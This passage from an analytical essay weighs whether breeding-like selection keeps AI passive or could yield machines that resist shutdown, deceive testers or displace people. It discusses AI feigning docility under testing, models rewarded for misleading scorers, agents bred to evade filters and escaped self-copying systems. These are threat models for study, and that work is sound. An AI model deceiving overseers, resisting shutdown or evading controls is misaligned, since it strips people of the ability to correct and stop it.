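The best-known experiment on breeding for tameness began in Siberia in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev led it, followed by his colleague Lyudmila Trut. It started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter offered each young fox food by hand while trying to stroke it. Some foxes fled or bit, some put up with it, and a few seemed to enjoy it. The team bred only the tamest, usually no more than one male in twenty and one female in five. They didn't train the foxes, because they wanted to select for inherited tameness.

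By the sixth generation, some pups were whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters like dogs, so the team added a new top category, the "domesticated elite". Trut reported in 1999 that this category included 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70% to 80% after 40 years. The team bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became more aggressive.

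In 2020 the biologist Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged the usual account of the experiment. The foxes' ancestors came from Canadian fur farms, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century, so some of the taming may have happened before the experiment began in 1959. Lord and colleagues also questioned the claim that selecting for tameness alone had produced floppy ears, white patches and curly tails, because they found that some of these traits already existed on the fur farms. They didn't dispute that the foxes became tamer.

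The experiment is therefore good evidence that strict selection can change behaviour towards people within decades. It is weaker evidence that selection can reduce the drive to survive, because a friendly fox can still struggle if somebody tries to kill it. Trut's team also controlled every mating and tested pups that did not know what the test was for, and AI developers may lack both advantages.

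### Hidden motives and feral machines

A sufficiently advanced AI system might understand that it is being tested. If it already wanted to survive, it could pretend to be docile so that developers would keep it. Boudry and Friederich agree that such a system would subvert its own domestication, but argue that this can't explain where selfishness comes from, because the system must be selfish before it has any reason to pretend. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

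Their reply works against deliberate pretence, but Ofria's digital organisms came to hide their copying speed without having any motives, and selfishness could in principle build up unnoticed in the same way. Ofria did notice, though, and improved his test, as Boudry and Friederich expect developers to do.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what could happen if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision. Such systems would be feral, like domestic animals that have escaped and breed as they please. If they also varied and competed for computing power and money, blind selection could produce machines that strive to dominate and aggressively resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich cite an extreme example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army walling off a huge area in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory,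 with the winners getting to reproduce.

They don't think escape would necessarily lead to blind selection. Intelligent machines might plan their own evolution, just as people plan the evolution of crops. But a machine that chose its successors would apply its own criteria. A machine trying to preserve a goal would have a reason to choose successors that protect that goal, so planned selection could also produce machines that resist people. In the domestication argument, machines stay passive because people do the choosing, and Müller and colleagues have since disputed how long that can last.

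### Tools and services instead of agents

People can also choose what kind of AI to build. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build very powerful AI as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. An agent would work out the route and then act on it. A tool like this only shows people information, so it has no opportunity to prevent its own shutdown.

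In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each performing a particular task with limited time and resources. He thought that together they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, including developing better services. In a self-reproducing factory of this kind, one service might schedule repairs, another order parts, and a third design a new factory when the owners asked for one. Each would stop when it finished its task, so keeping the factory running for decades would do little to help any of them complete its work.

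The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools, for two reasons. A tool has to wait for a person to approve each step, which is slow and expensive, and unworkable in areas like high-speed trading. An agent can also become more intelligent by acting, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the time, while a tool is limited to what people give it.

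Developments since then have mostly supported Branwen's view. Many AI products now act as well as advise. A coding agent, for example, edits files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic said its Claude models wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. A company that used AI only for advice couldn't work this way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained that some rivals say AI should be "just a tool" without making their products any different.

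Drexler's model has held up better than Karnofsky's because it allows a service to act within its task. Customers typically give a coding agent a specific job, such as fixing an error, and the agent stops when it has finished. This limits the agent less as jobs become longer and vaguer. A job like "keep this factory running" has no natural end and gives the agent a reason to stay in operation. Anthropic also says that each Claude model speeds up the development of the next, although Amodei doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself.

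LeCun expects people to stay in charge of AI systems even if the systems are better than people at research. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says AI will be "a tool for a long time" and compares scientists to supervisors directing doctoral students. He notes that the comparison fails in one respect, because doctoral students are supposed to become independent eventually.

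### Chess programs

LeCun and Manyika mention that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. The best programs have been stronger than any human for about two decades, and they are no harder to switch off than the weak ones of the 1970s. This supports Zador and LeCun's claim that intelligence doesn't bring a survival drive. The claim holds even for programs such as AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself instead of following human-written rules about good moves.

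However, those who expect machines to protect themselves would also predict that a program that can only choose chess moves will stay passive. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that such a program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. The success of chess programs therefore shows that skill alone doesn't create a will to live, but it doesn't help decide between the domestication view and Omohundro's.

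### What buyers want

The domestication view also depends on buyers preferring docile machines. Competition between companies can make products safer if customers care about safety. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which have become much safer while competing fiercely. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would lower its standards.

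Proponents of this view concede that AI has far more uses than aircraft and reactors and is much harder to understand, but they reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about genes, though they occasionally produced a poisonous potato variety. A bigger problem is that buyers can't select against traits they can't see. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a machine's tendency to resist shutdown may not show until somebody tries to shut it down.

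Buyers also want persistence and initiative. Somebody who leaves an agent working overnight doesn't want it to give up at the first error message or wait until morning for permission. If the systems that push hardest through obstacles also tend to be the ones that get around restrictions, buyers may select for resistance without wanting it. Animal breeders have an equation for this kind of side effect:

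Δr = G_rr β_r + G_rp β_p

Here Δr is the change in average resistance to being stopped over one generation. The numbers β_r and β_p measure how strongly buyers select for resistance and for persistence. G_rr measures how much systems differ in inherited resistance, and G_rp measures how much resistance and persistence vary together.

As an illustration, suppose the variance in resistance (G_rr) is 1 and the covariance between resistance and persistence (G_rp) is 0.5. Suppose also that buyers select for persistence with a strength of 0.4 and against resistance with a strength of 0.1. Resistance then changes by 1 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.1, so it rises even though every buyer dislikes it. It would fall only if selection against it were stronger than 0.2.

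Nobody knows these numbers for AI systems. The foxes' floppy ears are a doubtful example of selection for one trait bringing others with it, given Lord and colleagues' criticism. Unlike fox breeders, developers can train a model to keep going when it meets an error and to stop when a person tells it to, which would bring G_rp closer to zero.

Governments could add selection pressure where buyers apply too little. *No Self-interest Value for Machines* proposes that governments regulate the values of machines as they regulate cars, food and household chemicals. Inspectors could test whether a machine stops when ordered to in the middle of a valuable job, a test few customers would run.

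## The view that passive machines could displace people by being useful

A machine that always stops when ordered to would pass such an inspection, and its owners might then feel safe enough to buy many more. Some writers think machines like this could displace people simply by doing their jobs well, without ever resisting anyone. The novelist Samuel Butler made this argument in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

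### Butler's clover and steam engines

In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Butler suggested that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. People keep and improve the designs that serve them and abandon the rest, so watches might one day replace clocks entirely. He predicted that machines would become the superior race, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would still need people to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce.

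The letter later grew into the novel *Erewhon*, published in 1872, as Butler recalled in a preface to the book. The novel describes a country that has destroyed its advanced machines, and several chapters consist of *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so. Its fictional author admits that even the most advanced existing machines are "in themselves harmless", but he fears how quickly machines are changing.

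People in the novel object that machines have no reproductive system. In *The Machines*, the author replies that red clover can't reproduce unless a bumblebee visits it, yet nobody says clover lacks a reproductive system. The bee is part of the clover's system, and people could likewise be part of the machines'. He grants that no steam engine makes another, but special machines make each of its parts, so he thinks an engine is more like a city than an animal. His unit of reproduction is in effect a whole industry, as in Binder's calculation.

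Butler also has these opponents argue the domestication view, that people will let any machine die out once it stops being useful, so machines must always remain people's inferiors. The author answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He says people already depend on machines so heavily that the human race would be extinct in six weeks without them and the knowledge to make more. He also says that machines can't compete with one another, so people do the competing for them, and anyone who doesn't adopt the better machine falls behind the neighbours who do.

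The treatise is satire and often describes machines as if they were scheming, but neither dependence nor competition requires a machine to want anything. The 1863 letter goes too far when it claims that people who can't destroy every machine are already enslaved. People can't do without crops either, but crops don't govern them, and a farmer who has to grow something can still choose what to grow.

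### How fast usefulness can multiply machines

A simple formula expresses Butler's mechanism in money. Suppose a robot costs c to make, earns its owner r a year after paying for power and repairs, and lasts L years. Suppose also that owners spend a share s of these earnings on more robots. Each robot then pays for sr/c new ones a year, while about 1/L of the stock wears out, so the stock grows at the rate

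g = sr/c − 1/L

As an illustration, if a robot costs $30,000, earns $15,000 a year and lasts eight years, and owners spend 60% of the earnings on new robots, then purchases add 30% to the stock each year and retirements remove 12.5%. The stock grows by 17.5% a year and doubles in about four years, if factories can keep up.

The formula has no term for what the robot wants. A survival drive could affect the result only by changing one of the four quantities, most obviously L, if robots avoided the scrapyard. But for a population that multiplies in this way, being useful matters more than being hard to get rid of. Even if robots lasted forever, the growth rate would rise only to 30%, whereas doubling what each robot earns would raise it to 47.5%.

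Growth stops when each robot's earnings only just pay for its replacement, which happens when r = c/(sL), or $6,250 a year in the example. Earnings are likely to fall as robots become common, because owners give the first ones the most valuable work. Suppose earnings halve each time the number of robots quadruples. They would fall to $6,250 when there were about 5.8 times as many robots as at the start, or after two and a half doublings. Growth would last longer if robots were cheaper. If the cost fell to $15,000, growth would continue until each robot earned only $3,125 a year.

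Human demand limits the number of machines. A robot that picks strawberries earns money only while somebody will pay for strawberries, or for something else that strawberry growers help produce. The limit is loose if owners keep finding uses for more robots, and it could disappear if companies run by machines bought mainly from one another and nobody outside them had to want what they produced.

Moravec's communities of machines grew by the same compounding, but his assumption that nobody could halt that growth doesn't follow from the formula. Each of the formula's four quantities depends on decisions that people currently make, such as how long to keep a robot and what to do with its earnings.

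### Livestock and crops

Farm animals show how much something can multiply just by being useful. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the mass of carbon in each major group of living things. Cattle, pigs and other livestock contain about 0.1 billion tonnes, humans 0.06 billion, and all wild mammals 0.007 billion, so livestock outweigh wild mammals about fourteen to one. Domestic poultry contain more than twice as much carbon as all wild birds.

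Crops contain around 10 billion tonnes of carbon, only about 2% of the total for plants, largely because trees are so heavy. Bar-On and colleagues also estimate that the total mass of mammals has grown roughly fourfold since before humans spread, while that of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth. These historical comparisons are much less certain than the present-day figures. According to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, the media and campaigners have largely ignored the uncertainty in the estimate of how many large animals there used to be.

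None of these animals gained any power by becoming numerous. Farmers decide which cattle breed and when each one dies, and a fall in the price of beef can shrink a herd within a few years. Once tractors and lorries became cheaper, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960.

Cattle did, however, displace wild animals from grazing land, including their own wild ancestor, the aurochs, which died out in Poland in 1627. Cattle didn't have to attack the aurochs, because people wanted the land for cattle and the aurochs had no say. Useful machines could displace people in a similar way, even if they were as passive as cattle. The victims might be people who had no say over how many machines there were, while the owners did very well.

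Machines would need more than large numbers to displace their owners as well. People would have to depend on them so heavily that stopping them would do serious harm. People would also have to leave important decisions to machines, as they have never done with cattle. And competition would have to be strong enough that any owner who held back would lose out, because otherwise cautious owners could keep the decisions for themselves. Butler's treatise covers dependence and competition, but the machines of his day couldn't make decisions, so arguments about delegation came only with AI.

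### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made one such argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part of the catastrophe he describes, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and civilisation goes "out with a whimper". He thinks the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers, is probably wrong.

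Machine learning works by trying something, scoring the result and adjusting, so it is most effective where a score is available. One of Christiano's examples is crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 reported crimes a month, and an AI system compares two policies (the numbers are illustrative). Better street lighting would prevent 100 crimes. A longer complaint form would prevent none but would discourage 300 victims from reporting theirs. If the system is scored only on the number of reported crimes, it will recommend the form, because reports would fall to 700 instead of 900. It would do this without any intent to deceive, and would stop recommending the form if someone replaced the score with a better measure of crime.

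For a while, people would notice such failures and improve the scores. But Christiano expects companies, governments and voters to rely more and more on machines for information about how things are going, and these machines would have been trained on scores too. Company profits could rise while customers were being manipulated, and investors could grow rich on paper while losing control of what they owned. Most people might never agree that something had gone badly wrong. Human reasoning would have less influence on events each year.

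Christiano's second part concerns "greedy" patterns that emerge in training and try to expand their own influence. This is a version of the argument from selection, and its outcome is closer to a seizure of power. The argument in the first part holds even if no such patterns appear.

This view's weak point is the claim that machines make the gap between what people measure and what they want much wider than human institutions already do. Police forces were manipulating crime figures long before computers. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this part of the story is likely enough to worry about, though it presents none of its objections as decisive. Language models are also quite good at following vague instructions that nobody could turn into a number. This helps narrow the gap, but developers get much of that ability by training models on people's ratings of their answers,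 and those ratings are also measurements, which a model can raise by flattery.

In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano put more weight on human understanding, and thought the most likely dangers came in a world where very few humans understood the most important areas of activity. An owner in that world could have an off switch for every machine but not know which one to use.

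### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. The best known is about what he calls the production web.

The scenario starts with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can do most of their work, and companies that don't use it start to fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster than any human could, so they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it. The web sells people excellent products at very low prices, so courts and regulators struggle to identify any harm. Board members can no longer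 tell whether their own companies are serving people or only keeping them happy. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the web for their basic needs. The web then uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that produces much the same outcome whichever agents carry out its parts. If one company refuses to automate its management, a rival takes its customers and the process continues. Changing the motives of a single company or AI system therefore makes little difference.

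The growth formula shows one way this competition could work. Two machine-run companies might both use the robots in the earlier example. One pays 40% of its earnings to human shareholders and grows at 17.5% a year. The other pays them nothing and reinvests everything, so it grows at 37.5%. If they start at the same size, the second will be about 55 times as large after 20 years. The company that does less for people would then make up almost the whole industry, even though both companies might obey every order they receive.

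An obvious objection is that a fully automated company can still work for its shareholders while trading in the same web of companies just as efficiently. Its shareholders might happily forgo dividends for 20 years and then ask for a much larger payout. The displacement scenario therefore depends on people losing the ability to tell good management from bad, or to collect what the company owes them. It also takes years, during which owners, courts and governments would all have to keep failing to coordinate.

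Critch's companies don't stay passive either. In the final stage, people can't shut them down, partly because their plants are well defended. Anyone could enter the plants of a truly passive web of companies and shut them down, but people who relied on the web for food might not dare to.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that large institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but in large part because they need people in order to function. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideas can't spread without human minds. If machines could do all this more cheaply, institutions would have much less reason to look after anyone, even if every law protecting people stayed in force.

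Suppose, for illustration, that a state gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending. If a tenth of them go on strike, it loses 8% of its revenue. If machines later generate most of the wealth and people supply only 10% of the revenue, the same strike loses the state 1%. The strikers would have the same legal rights as before, but the government could ignore them with little loss of revenue.

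People usually correct one institution by using another, such as by electing a government that regulates companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this becomes harder when all institutions drift in the same direction. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying. Governments competing with other states don't want to slow those companies down. AI systems write more of the news and entertainment that shape voters' opinions. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could leave people with no way to recover their influence, and could even lead to human extinction, without any coordinated attempt by machines to gain power.

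The view's closest historical comparison is with states that depend on oil revenue. Rulers who can pay their soldiers with oil money have less need of their citizens' consent, and many such states are badly governed. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. Retired people are also hard for the theory to explain. They do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence in most democracies, because they vote and own property. However, workers have a reason to protect pensions that they hope to collect themselves. No large group of people has yet kept its influence for generations in a society that needed nothing from any human.

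Critics also reply that if AI systems are loyal to their users, people can ask them how to avoid losing influence, and a good adviser would warn them if they were losing it. This is a serious reply, but an adviser loyal to one company's owner might correctly tell her that she will go bankrupt unless she automates, and her rivals' advisers would tell them the same. Good advice to each owner separately doesn't produce an agreement among them, although the advisers might help negotiate one.

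In a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complained that people often answer the argument by moving the hard part of the problem somewhere else. For example, they tell somebody worried about wages that the state will redistribute wealth, without explaining why the state would keep doing so. His complaint is fair when nobody gives that explanation, but it doesn't show that none exists. Norway suggests that institutions set up in advance can last.

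### From product to part

In 2026 the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey described a more radical outcome, in which people and machines merge and evolve as a unit. Evolution has produced such mergers before, as when genes joined into chromosomes and single cells formed bodies. In each case, entities that had reproduced separately came to reproduce as a whole, and natural selection began to act on that whole.

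Biologists usually study mergers between partners that already existed. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) considers cases in which a line of descent produces the new part itself. He thinks people could easily miss such a transition because the new part looks like a mere product or tool. Transmissible cancers show that something produced from within can begin a line of its own. In Tasmanian devils and dogs, tumour cells have escaped the animal they arose in and spread from host to host for many generations.

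Rainey distinguishes three routes for AI, and none of them requires a machine to want anything:

- AI systems persist without reproducing and change the conditions under which people live and have children. People remain the only part that evolves in the usual sense.
- AI systems reproduce and evolve as separate lines, and form partnerships with people, as some microbes do with their hosts.
- Parents pass AI systems on to their children. If the child's system derives from the parents' and carries what it learned from them, person and machine form a combination that has offspring resembling itself.

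Selection can act on a combination only if the combination itself, not just one of the partners, meets Lewontin's three conditions. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit the first route, which on its own doesn't create a new evolutionary individual.

His most concrete example is a business. Businesses compete and differ from one another, but they don't ordinarily reproduce, because moving an organisation's knowledge to a new place takes a lot of work. If an AI system held a company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions, the owners could copy the system to another city and hire new staff around it. Competition would then favour companies whose copies were successful. Staff who went along with the system's decisions would be more likely to keep their jobs.

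Thore Schönfeldt, whose ideas about business Rainey acknowledges, develops this example in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. He suggests that such companies might outcompete purely human ones, and that the people and AI agents inside them might both lose autonomy without anyone intending it. His results are theoretical and preliminary. Fast-food chains already copy their routines from one town to the next, but their employees can still go home after a shift and look for another job.

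Rainey draws a warning from the origin of complex cells. When two ancient microbes merged, one became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. It lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus, which derives from the other microbe. Rainey points out that evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee control to the lineage that started the merger. People might therefore end up like mitochondria, essential and well supplied but with little control.

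The analogy shows what is possible in principle but gives little indication of how soon it might happen. Mitochondria lost their genes over a vast number of generations, and human generations take decades. Hiring and firing could change behaviour at work much faster, but only by changing who gets which job, and a law could reverse that. Rainey calls the whole analysis speculative. An earlier draft of the paper also includes a comparison with language that points the other way. Every child acquires a language and human society would be unthinkable without one, yet language has not acquired interests apart from those of its speakers.

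The biologist Michael Hochberg, who co-wrote an earlier paper on the same idea with Rainey, is more relaxed about it. According to heise online's *Research*, a news report on that paper, he says that such a transformation would be "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening", since earlier ones also produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. But those transformations may not have been good for the organisms that were absorbed, such as the ancestors of mitochondria.

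### The reprieve of GPT-4o

People have already persuaded a company to bring back an AI system because they liked it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, a model it had offered since 2024, from its chatbot ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some described GPT-4o as a friend or said they relied on it for emotional support, while others preferred its writing style. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore it for paying customers.

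GPT-4o's users acted to save it without the model having to do anything, much as Butler's bee acts for the clover. Their attachment came partly from training, since OpenAI had used people's feedback to make the model pleasant to talk to. In April 2025 the company had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering, explaining that it had given too much weight to short-term signals such as thumbs-up ratings. Selecting for what people liked had unintentionally made the model harder to remove.

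The reprieve lasted six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some of them again campaigned to keep it, but this time the company retired it as planned.

So attachment delayed the withdrawal but didn't prevent it. Customers had a newer model to switch to, no important service stopped working, and keeping the old model running cost OpenAI money. The case tests only whether attachment can protect a machine. A model that ran a country's payment system would have far more powerful defenders, most of whom wouldn't need to be attached to it to want it kept running.

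### Whether owners and voters can stop a passive machine

One objection to all these arguments is that a passive machine, by definition, lets people switch it off. Its owners can stop it if they don't like what it does, and if they won't, voters can elect somebody who will. On this view, displacement is just a series of choices that people are free to reverse.

The objection is correct for any single machine, but it overlooks how one owner's decision can affect everyone else. Suppose 100 companies are each deciding whether to hand their management over to AI (the numbers are illustrative). A company that does so gains 5, but every company, itself included, loses 0.1 in influence over the economy. Each company is therefore 4.9 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. If they all automate, each gains 5 and loses 10, which leaves it 5 worse off than if none had. Any owner could still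 switch its machines off, but an owner that did so alone would lose a further 4.9.

A law can solve this problem. A fine of more than 4.9 for automating management would make holding back the better choice for every company, and all of them would be better off. Voters therefore matter more to the objection than owners do. But suppose the 100 companies are spread equally over four countries. If one country bans automated management on its own, the ban costs each of its 25 companies 5 and saves each only 2.5. Its voters then have a reason to repeal the ban unless the other countries adopt it too.

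Governments have sometimes acted together against a useful, passive technology. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Only a few companies made them, and substitutes were available. Coal has been much harder to give up. A coal-fired power station has no will to survive, and its owners can shut it down in an afternoon. Governments have known for decades about the damage coal does, but the world still burns billions of tonnes of it a year because people need electricity and many earn their living from coal. Machines that did most of the world's work would be more like coal than like the ozone-depleting chemicals.

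Christiano goes further in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He expects that people will eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because almost all of those acting in the world will be AI systems that don't want them to and could clearly stop anyone who tried. This assumes that the machines will by then resist, which implies that truly passive ones would leave the choice with people, however unpleasant it had become.

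Stopping a passive machine is easy in its early years, but there is little visible harm to justify it. Later the harm may be obvious, but by then the human workers who could take over have retired or were never trained. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma for technology in general in 1980. If owners forget how to do a machine's job, they can lose the practical ability to stop it even though the machine hasn't changed.

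Governments could preserve that ability. Hospitals already maintain generators that they rarely use, and a state could require power companies, banks and food distributors to show each year that they can run for a month with their AI systems off. But spare staff and regular drills cost money, so companies that skipped them would have lower prices. The requirement would therefore also have to apply to competitors abroad, or come with a subsidy large enough to cover the added cost.

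## Whether people keep control of selection once machines copy and improve themselves

A rule that power companies must be able to run without their AI systems works only while people decide which systems exist. Boudry and Friederich expect people to keep deciding this, which would keep machines passive, though they concede that machines that reproduce freely could become dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that people will stay in charge for long. Both sides largely agree about what selection without human direction would do, but disagree about how soon it could happen.

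### Many breeders instead of one

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues published a paper criticising the comparison with domestication. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* answered their objections one by one. He condensed the essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which the journal published with a reply in July. His *What Does AI Want?* responded to that reply later that year.

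Müller and colleagues object that the comparison assumes central control over copying. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights, alter it and pass it on. Hobbyists, customers and competitors all choose by their own criteria, so they think the process looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops had no central breeder either, and that thousands of people shaped them, often without meaning to. He thinks many breeders are less likely than one to push every line towards selfishness, because they want different things.

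Both points can be true, because one is about what becomes common and the other is about what survives at all. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,000 people each have a copy of a model that resists shutdown, and each person has an independent 99% chance of deleting it. On average only ten copies would remain, but the chance that everybody deletes theirs is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A few bad-tempered bulls on scattered farms matter little because bulls multiply slowly and need a farmer's help, but if a model can copy itself, a few remaining copies may be enough for it to spread.

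Selection also continues after a developer releases a model. Müller and colleagues note that a platform may keep the agents that hold people's attention or get past filters, while criminals keep the ones that are best at attacking. Boudry accepts this but still counts it as breeding. He gives the example of tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible and caused harm in pursuit of profit. He says calling such products selfish is like claiming that poodle genes manipulate us into liking fluffy dogs.

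His distinction identifies who is to blame, but the machines may end up much the same either way. A spammer who discards every agent that a filter catches is selecting for evasion as effectively as any blind process. An agent bred this way may be no harder for the spammer to stop, just as a guard dog that attacks strangers can still obey its handler. But if the spammer loses track of it, everyone else has to deal with an agent bred to avoid detection.

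### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues' other main objection is that developers breed AI for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be harder to control. Boudry responds by pointing to the record of chess programs. He thinks a desire for self-preservation has to come from either a programmer or thousands of generations of blind selection.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues put more weight on ability than on desire. They argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. A system with that leverage might gain the ability to copy itself with heritable variation, and blind selection could then begin.

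Boudry doubts that language models deceive in the way a moth with deceptive wing markings does. The moth has no idea what it is doing, but its genes spread if the markings fool predators. A deployed language model "has no such stake", he writes, because its future propagation doesn't depend on fooling anyone.

This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, in which he argues that deception lowers a model's prospects because developers retrain models that deceive. If they retrain only the models they catch, a model that deceives successfully avoids retraining, so there is a feedback loop after all. The loop is slow if it works only through releases, since at four a year the 128 generations in the earlier worked example would take 32 years. But training also makes many small adjustments within each model, and these can reinforce whatever scores well, including answers that mislead the person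 or program doing the scoring.

Müller and colleagues also worry that people will be able to judge complex systems only by their behaviour. Boudry replies that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a bad dog could do only local damage, and Müller and colleagues are concerned with rare, catastrophic failures.

### Eradication and resistance

Boudry agrees with his critics that if AI systems began to reproduce in the wild, attempts to destroy them would favour the ones that were hardest to destroy, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He compares this to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who chops an enchanted broom in two, but both halves keep fetching water.

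Doctors can partly prevent drug resistance by giving several drugs at once. If one bacterium in a million can survive each of two drugs, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in a trillion can survive both. Similarly, if AI systems varied at random, the chance of one evading two independent controls would be the product of the chances of evading each. The controls would be less effective against a system that had information about both and could design a single change to defeat them.

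Boudry expects a long arms race in which docile AI systems hunt feral ones. He also expects escaped systems to start out tame, because people have controlled the evolution of AI for its entire existence. The coronavirus behind the 2020 pandemic, by contrast, came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild. A reader of the essay added that feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. This suggests that the first escaped systems might be fairly harmless, but it is less reassuring about their descendants.

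Boudry also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite that kills every host has nowhere left to live. A self-maintaining machine with full closure doesn't need people, so it would be more like a competitor. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that efficient self-copying systems would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. Boudry acknowledges that humans hunted several large mammals to extinction, but replies that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people. The domesticated systems would probably start with far more computing power, since feral ones would have to steal or buy theirs.

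Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents, but thinks somebody will probably release some eventually, by accident or out of malice. On policy, he still disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how cautious to be before then. They invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious harm. Boudry objects that precaution has done great harm before. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, and a ban on a genetically modified rice for stunted growth and blindness caused by vitamin A deficiency.

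### Keeping the instructions elsewhere

Engineers have also looked for ways to make copying safe by design. In the 1990s the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who worked on manufacturing with molecule-sized machines, proposed a broadcast architecture. A central computer holds the only tape describing the machines, whereas in von Neumann's scheme every machine carries its own. The computer sends instructions to all the machines at once, for instance as pressure waves in the liquid around them. Each machine has little more than a receiver and the tools to carry out the current step.

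These machines can still build more of their kind, but they stop when the broadcast stops. They also have no description of their own that could mutate and pass to their offspring. If a receiver is faulty, its machine may build a bad part, but the next machine follows the original instructions again.

An AI model that runs only in its developer's data centres has some of the same advantages. Customers send requests and receive answers without having the weights, so OpenAI could retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it chose. People who download an open-weight model have their own copy of the weights, and the developer can't take it back.

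The safety of the broadcast architecture depends on who controls the transmitter. If the owners let an AI system write the instructions, that system decides what gets built. Distance is also a problem because a radio signal from Earth takes over a second to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. The software running a factory on Mars would therefore need to make many decisions itself.

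In 1986 Drexler, who later proposed the model of AI services, warned that tiny self-copying machines might escape and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody needs to build machines capable of this. A small factory could make products, including parts for more factories, from refined chemicals, electricity and instructions that people supply. It wouldn't need to move around, use natural materials or be able to mutate.

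A machine that could live in the wild would also need all these abilities, which would make it harder to design and probably worse at manufacturing. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that runaway replicators were unlikely to arise by accident and that governments should prohibit them. They were more concerned about weapons made with the same technology.

They showed that useful replicators don't have to be autonomous, but a manufacturer may still want autonomy. The lunar factory would be worth building only if it could supply itself from local soil and sunlight, and customers pay extra for AI agents that work without supervision. In those markets, the best-selling machines are likely to be more autonomous than a desktop factory.

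### What a checksum can and can't guarantee

Where machines do carry their own description, engineers can make random copying errors almost irrelevant by checking each copy against a checksum, a number that a fixed procedure calculates from a file. A good 256-bit checksum has 2^256, or roughly 10^77, possible values, and changing a single bit of the file gives what is in effect a new random value, so the chance that a randomly corrupted copy has the right checksum is about 1 in 10^77.

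If a billion machines each made a billion faulty copies a second for ten billion years, they would make about 3 × 10^35 faulty copies, and the chance that any of them passed the check would be about 3 in 10^42. If the machines discard every copy that fails, the population doesn't meet Lewontin's condition of variation, so it can grow or die out but can't evolve.

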